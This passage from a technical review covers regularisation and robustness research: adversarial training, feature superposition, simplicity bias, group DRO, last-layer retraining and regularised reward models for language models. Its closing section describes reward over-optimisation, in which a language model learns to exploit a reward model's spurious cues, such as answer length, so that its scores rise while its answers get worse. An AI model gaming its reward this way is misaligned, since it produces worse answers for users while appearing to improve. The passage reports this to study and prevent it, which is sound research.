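| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Robust accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points on these four data sets, and standard accuracy rose on all but one. These gains came on top of early stopping, so weight decay can provide a further benefit if developers apply it well. The result also supports the first and third steps of the chain more clearly than most tests of weight decay on ordinary networks do. Once adversarial training has discouraged a model from relying on fragile cues, a regulariser that reduces overfitting can improve accuracy both with and without an attack.

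The reason the method works is less clear. On CIFAR-10, the final weight norm was a fifth of that with constant decay, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this may help the network generalise. But normalisation layers cancel much of the effect of smaller weights, so the benefit may instead come from how the changing decay alters the course of training.

### Hard training examples

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces robust overfitting to particular training images. The paper ranks images by how often the network misclassifies them during training. The hardest ones tend to be atypical of their class or mislabelled.

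Attacks make such examples even harder, as a linear classifier with the logistic loss shows. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of its correct class. If a hard example has a score of 1 and an easy one a score of 4, an attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises this quantity from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard example, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. Hard examples therefore affect the weights much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

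Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, the adversarially trained network started classifying the hard images correctly under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images started to fall at the same time. Its accuracy on the easy images did not change. Both changes were greater with larger training budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly.

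Lee and colleagues tested whether the hard images caused the decline by removing them from training after pass 100. Test accuracy improved in both kinds of network, and it improved more under adversarial training. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because only the training images differed. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.3% compared with 87.2% for the full set.

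A developer who removes hard images has to choose a difficulty cutoff, and some hard images contain useful information. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images but smooth their labels in proportion to their difficulty. An image misclassified in 40% of passes gets twice as much smoothing as one misclassified in 20%. This reduces the benefit of memorising an untypical image's label, and they report that it improved robustness across several data sets and training methods. Like early stopping, and unlike the attack inside the training objective, it limits how closely the network fits chance patterns in its training data.

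### Features that share a dimension

The data sets of Ilyas and colleagues show that photographs contain fragile cues. The way a network stores features may add to its vulnerability, according to the superposition hypothesis. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using only 512 internal dimensions.

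Suppose a network has a single number, h, to record two rare defects of a mango, a bruise of size a and a wormhole of size b. It can store h = a − b, and read the bruise as max(0, h) and the wormhole as max(0, −h). Each reading is exact as long as no mango has both defects. But if a seller adds a fake wormhole of size 1 to a mango with a bruise of size 1, h is zero and the network detects neither.

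With more features and dimensions, each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is the interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but that is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so the interference is usually small. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing feature j directly shifts its reading by 0.1, and changing the other 50 shifts it by a further 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

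### Removing superposition in a toy model

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea with an artificial task. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A small linear network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether an attack had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer.

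PGD found attacks that closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the interference, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave the layer as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the amount of superposition themselves. However, a network with enough dimensions can also learn the exact rule, which could also explain the result, since such a network cannot have adversarial examples by their definition. They partly address this by showing that when they forced one class to keep its own direction, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

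The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the training data were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and attacks built on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

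Traces of the same mechanism also appeared in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In networks for CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before the final layer, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would affect (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

Weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in networks without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the internal signals fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may therefore make networks more vulnerable to attack. Han and colleagues took a similar loss of independent directions in language models as a sign that decay keeps a network from fitting noise. Both could be true, since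 a network may discard noise and still pack its remaining features more tightly. But the correlation describes what successful attacks look like, not how often they succeed, so it does not show that stronger decay made these networks easier to fool.

### What adversarial training does to interference

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is active less often, so they could vary superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition. Networks whose features shared a dimension in opposite directions were less vulnerable than this trend would suggest, so the way features overlap matters as well as how many there are.

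They then trained the same networks adversarially, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as high with adversarial training as without it. The toy model therefore provides evidence that changing superposition affects robustness and that training for robustness affects superposition.

In real networks the evidence covers only the second direction, because researchers cannot yet set the amount of superposition in a network like ResNet-18, or even measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's signals from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the signals of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. But signals that vary in fewer ways would also be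 easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap less. In another test, PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351, while the weaker FGSM raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features at once.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to study which features adversarial training removes. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the features they dropped had higher average interference than those they kept. Elimadi then created data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

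This neatly illustrates a regulariser that selects robust features, but the design makes the outcome unsurprising. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the attack budget is about 1, roughly five times the value of an active weak feature, so the attacker can easily erase it. Dropping the weak feature adds a squared error of at most 0.04, whereas dropping a strong one can add 36. In real images, by contrast, fragile cues can be among the most useful for prediction.

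The finding about interference is also less certain than the count of dropped features. Elimadi rescaled the features' directions before comparing them, but a dropped feature's weights are so close to zero that its direction may mean little. He also limited the study to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently removed more features. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a small network drop fragile features, but not that high interference is the reason or that large networks behave the same way.

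### The law of robustness

If robust networks pack their features less tightly, they may need to be larger. The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved, gives a separate reason to expect that robustness requires large networks. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. If L is 1, an input change of length 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.1.

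The law applies to models that fit noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would allow. As summarised in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), such a model can keep L at a moderate, fixed level only if it has at least on the order of n · d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, this is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, ignoring constants. Fitting the labels without limiting L takes far fewer parameters.

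The proof assumes that the inputs are distributed so that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. Any given smooth function is then unlikely to match random noise, so a model needs an enormous range of possible functions to include one that does. The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters can still have a very large L.

A later result by Wu and colleagues drops the assumption about the inputs, but its lower bound is much weaker, requiring L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.014, and a hundred times as much data would raise it to 1.020.

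Neither result says whether a model that withstands attacks on its training inputs will also withstand them on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke left that connection as an open problem, and More and colleagues try to make it for regression with squared error. Let E be the average squared error on untouched training inputs, σ² the variance of the label noise and ε the attack budget. They prove that

robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√E + Lε)²

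An attack of size ε can shift a prediction by at most Lε, so a model with training error E has a robust training error of at most (√E + Lε)². Its expected error on new data is at least σ², the noise level, with or without an attack. Suppose σ² = 0.25, E = 0.04 and ε = 0.1. If L is 1, the gap between the robust errors on new and training data is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If L is 3, the lower bound on this gap is zero. A smooth model that fits noise can therefore have a low robust error on its training data while its robust error on new data stays at or above the noise level. The same happened in linear regression, where fitting noisy labels exactly could be the best defence on the training inputs.

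More and colleagues use this gap to derive new lower bounds on L. The bound still grows as n^(1/d) when they consider all functions with a given L, and it also depends on the attack budget when they consider only functions with a low robust error. They ran no experiments, and their bounds do not directly involve the number of parameters, so the work does not yet explain how a network's size affects its robustness on new data.

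Rice and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. As width increased, the robust test error at the end of training showed double descent, and the lowest error reached during training kept falling. But at every width, the final error was well above the lowest, so extra parameters improved robustness without removing the need for early stopping.

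## Regularisation and spurious cues under changed data

After adversarial training, a model can still rely on a spurious cue, such as the water behind a duck, that fails on photographs from a different source. Like a predictive but fragile cue, a spurious cue recurs in every sample from the same source, so reducing overfitting does not discourage its use. A penalty on complexity can even favour the spurious cue if it is the simplest one available.

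### When the simpler cue is the wrong one

Suppose every brown mango in the buyer's record is good and every green one is bad, and the good ones are also neither too hard nor too mushy. Colour or softness alone then classifies the record perfectly. Colour is spurious because it fails at the market that sells the green variety, while softness works at both markets. But softness needs two cut-offs, to exclude mangoes that are too hard and those that are too mushy, while colour needs only one.

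Let x be +1 for brown and −1 for green, and let s be 0 for the right softness, −1 for too hard and +1 for too mushy. A two-layer ReLU network can give every good mango a score of 1 and every bad one a score of −1 in either of these ways:

colour: max(0, x + 1) − 1

softness: 1 − 2·max(0, s) − 2·max(0, −s)

The colour network has one neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so its squared weights, leaving out the constants, add up to 2. The softness network has two neurons, and its total is at least 8. If a quarter of a network's score came from the softness neurons and the rest from the colour neuron, its total would be 3.5. The ridge penalty is therefore lowest when the network uses only colour.

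This calculation, which does not come from the literature, compares finished networks and does not show which one training finds. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested that question on artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They counted a cue as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. In one data set, a single cut on one of 50 variables separates the classes. Each of the other 49 also predicts the label perfectly, but the classes alternate in five bands along it, so it needs four cuts.

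They tested which variables a trained network used by shuffling some of them across the test examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple variable reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones had no effect on it. The result was the same for several network designs, and even with 249 complex variables and one simple one.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" also tested image classifiers on pictures that had either an MNIST zero above a photograph of a car or an MNIST one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard classifiers used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. In a further test with seven bands per variable, neither ℓ2 penalties nor dropout made the networks use the complex variables.

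Shah and colleagues then made the simple variable uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it could predict only 95% of labels, while the banded variables still predicted all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept whichever did best on validation data. The networks still relied on the simple variable. Their accuracy was 98% to almost 100% on the training data and about 95% on new data, so they had memorised many of the examples where the simple variable was uninformative.

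Weight decay above 0.0005 prevented this memorisation, and accuracy was then 95% on both training and new data. This is the highest accuracy possible with the simple variable alone, whereas a network that had switched to the banded variables could have reached 100%. Weight decay removed the overfitting, but the network apparently still relied on the simple variable.

Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. Shah and colleagues built data with ten simpler variables that separate the classes by a small margin and ten more complex ones that separate them by a larger margin. Adversarially trained networks used only the simpler variables. When the perturbations allowed in training were too large for a classifier using only those variables to withstand, training failed and the networks performed at chance, even though a classifier using all twenty variables could have withstood them.

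Simplicity is easier to define in these data sets than in ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data for this reason, and they give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for the model than another's.

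### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss gives little weight to examples with large margins, so a network can stop learning new cues once it has found one that works. Once colour alone has raised a mango's margin from 0 to 5, that mango contributes about 1/75 as much to the gradient, so the network can learn little from it about softness.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formalised it for a network approximated as linear in its weights. They proved that when two features are coupled in training, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The loss in their theorem already includes weight decay. In a two-dimensional example, they also found that weight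 decay, dropout and batch normalisation did not make a network use a second cue it had neglected.

Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation can also prevent overfitting. On new data from the same source, the strongest features still work, and many of the neglected features would only have led the network to overfit. The tendency that helps a network generalise within one source can therefore make it depend on a spurious cue when the source changes.

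Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the scores that the network outputs:

(λ/2) · Σ (score)²

Penalising large scores limits the response to the dominant feature and lets weaker features grow. One experiment tested this on coloured MNIST digits, where colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the score penalty. A network trained on grey digits, which have no colour to rely on, reached 73.0%.

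However, they had tuned the methods with access to the reversed test data, which a developer would not normally have. The penalised network had also learned the colour cue. When they removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks were right 9.4% of the time, but the penalised one was less confident. The digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour in its predictions when both were present.

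### Training on the worst-off group

A developer who suspects a particular spurious cue can account for it in the training objective. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided their data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious cue. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in about 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

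Their second data set, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious cue, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, then updates the network using the reweighted losses. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

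Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with both objectives. They set the weak ℓ2 penalty to the usual 0.0001, and the strong one to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives each network's average accuracy on test images, then its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Data and penalty | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
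|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weak | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, weak | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The ordinary CelebA networks are a counterexample to the second step of the chain. The strong penalty raised average test accuracy by a point and, in the worst group, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 59 points to less than 3. The network overfitted less by both measures, but its accuracy in the worst group fell. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by nearly 39 points.

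### Why the penalty needs an objective that names the groups

With a weak penalty, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, including the rare ones. Both objectives were then close to their minimum, so group DRO had little left to improve. The networks could classify the 56 waterbirds on land correctly by memorising them, which does not help with new ones.

A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image, so the objective determines which errors remain. Misclassifying all 56 of those birds adds only 1.2 percentage points to the average training error, so ordinary training can leave them misclassified and still rely on the background. Under group DRO, the same errors would make the worst group's error 100%, so the network must find a rule that works for all four groups, and the penalty prevents it from memorising individual images instead. With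 the strong penalty, training accuracy in the worst group was 35.7% under ordinary training and 97.5% under group DRO.

Early stopping had the same effect. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% with ordinary training and 86.0% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. The task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% under ordinary training and 77.7% under group DRO. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help BERT, so the benefit depends on the regulariser as well as the objective.

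Even with a strong penalty, a model overfits small groups more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images but 0.03 for one of 3,500, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 3 points.

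Simpler methods that use group labels also help. Sagawa and colleagues sampled images equally often from every group, tuned the penalty and stopping time, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same tuning reached 63.7% and 47.8%. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The score penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues is a partial exception to the need for group labels. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% without group labels in the objective, and lowered average accuracy by 3 points. But this variant pulled the scores towards a chosen target instead of zero, and both the target and the penalty strength were tuned separately for blond and dark hair. Because the penalty acts on the scores, the result does not show that an ordinary weight penalty would help.

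### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious cue may still have learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds reached 94%. The networks could recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

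Kirichenko and colleagues therefore propose to keep the trained network and replace only its last layer:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the usual way.
2. Take a smaller held-out set and discard examples at random until every group is the same size.
3. Record the signals that enter the last layer for these examples, and rescale each signal to mean zero and variance 1.
4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty.

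They repeat the last fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The penalty matters because the balanced set is small compared with the number of signals and because, as in the lasso, the penalty can set the weights of unhelpful signals to zero. In a balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so signals that carry only information about the background are unhelpful. A fit with the same penalty on the original data would probably keep those signals, because there the background does help predict the bird.

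| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Last-layer retraining gives results close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. It needs group labels only for the held-out examples, but the developer still has to know the spurious cue and label it.

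The held-out examples should also be new to the network. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on new examples, but 80.7% when they used a balanced part of the original training data. Training every layer from scratch on the small balanced set gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds, so most of the useful features came from the original, unbalanced data. Earlier training on ImageNet also contributed useful features, since last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds without it.

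These results qualify those of Shah and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked digits on other images in a similar way and made the top digit agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. But when the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still classify it accurately. When the lower image was a car or truck and agreement was 100%, a new last layer did no better than one fitted to a network trained only on the digits. Simplicity bias therefore often affects which features a network uses more than which it learns, but a shortcut that always agrees with the label can prevent it from learning a difficult feature at all.

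The gains were smaller when the changes to the data were not designed around a single known cue. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on a mix of ordinary photographs and versions with the original texture replaced. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.2% on drawings and other renditions of the same objects, and from 39.8% to 40.7% on corrupted photographs. It fell from 76.0% to 74.5% on ordinary photographs.

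### Reward models

Spurious cues also affect the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one scores higher. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. For an answer with score r, the reward model's loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

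where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the logistic loss with the difference in scores as the margin, so gradient starvation could occur here too. Suppose people usually preferred the longer answer in the training pairs. If length alone gives a difference of 5, the reward model has little left to learn from what the answers contain.

Training the language model then makes the problem worse, because the model learns to write longer answers than any in the pairs. The reward model has to score answers unlike its training data, and its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

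Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent it with a different kind of regulariser. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the output layer that predicts text with a new one that gives a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the features that the language model had already learned. Yang and colleagues keep the old output layer alongside the new one and minimise

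(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

Both layers take the same internal signals (the hidden states) as input, so those signals must remain useful for generating text. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer.

They motivate this with a min-max problem similar to adversarial training, in which the opponent is a language model that searches for high-reward answers while staying close to the original model. The final method simplifies this problem and omits the search.

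They trained reward models with two billion parameters on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs of answers from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Both differ from the training data in their questions and answers.

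| Method and training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Label smoothing, 400,000 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Three models combined, 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| Text-generation loss, 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Standard, 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Label smoothing, 40,000 | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
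| Three models combined, 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Text-generation loss, 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, the text-generation loss added 1.1 points on familiar data but 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. A developer who compared methods on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback would have seen little of the benefit. Label smoothing, which only limits confidence, improved just one of the six results.

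Yang and colleagues also froze the language model's features and trained only a new scoring layer, which left the least room to overfit. With 400,000 pairs, that model had the lowest scores in the comparison, 63.8% on familiar data and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment, so tighter restriction does not explain the gain. The text-generation loss lets the features adapt, but requires them to keep information that training on the pairs alone might not preserve.

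Yang and colleagues argue that their method stops the reward model from overfitting to spurious features. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, but neither new test set isolates length or style, so the figures do not show which cues the model stopped using. Yang and colleagues also report less over-optimisation when a language model was trained against the regularised reward model. They judged the answers in those experiments with a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If people in that collection tended to choose longer answers, the larger model may have learned to score such answers higher.
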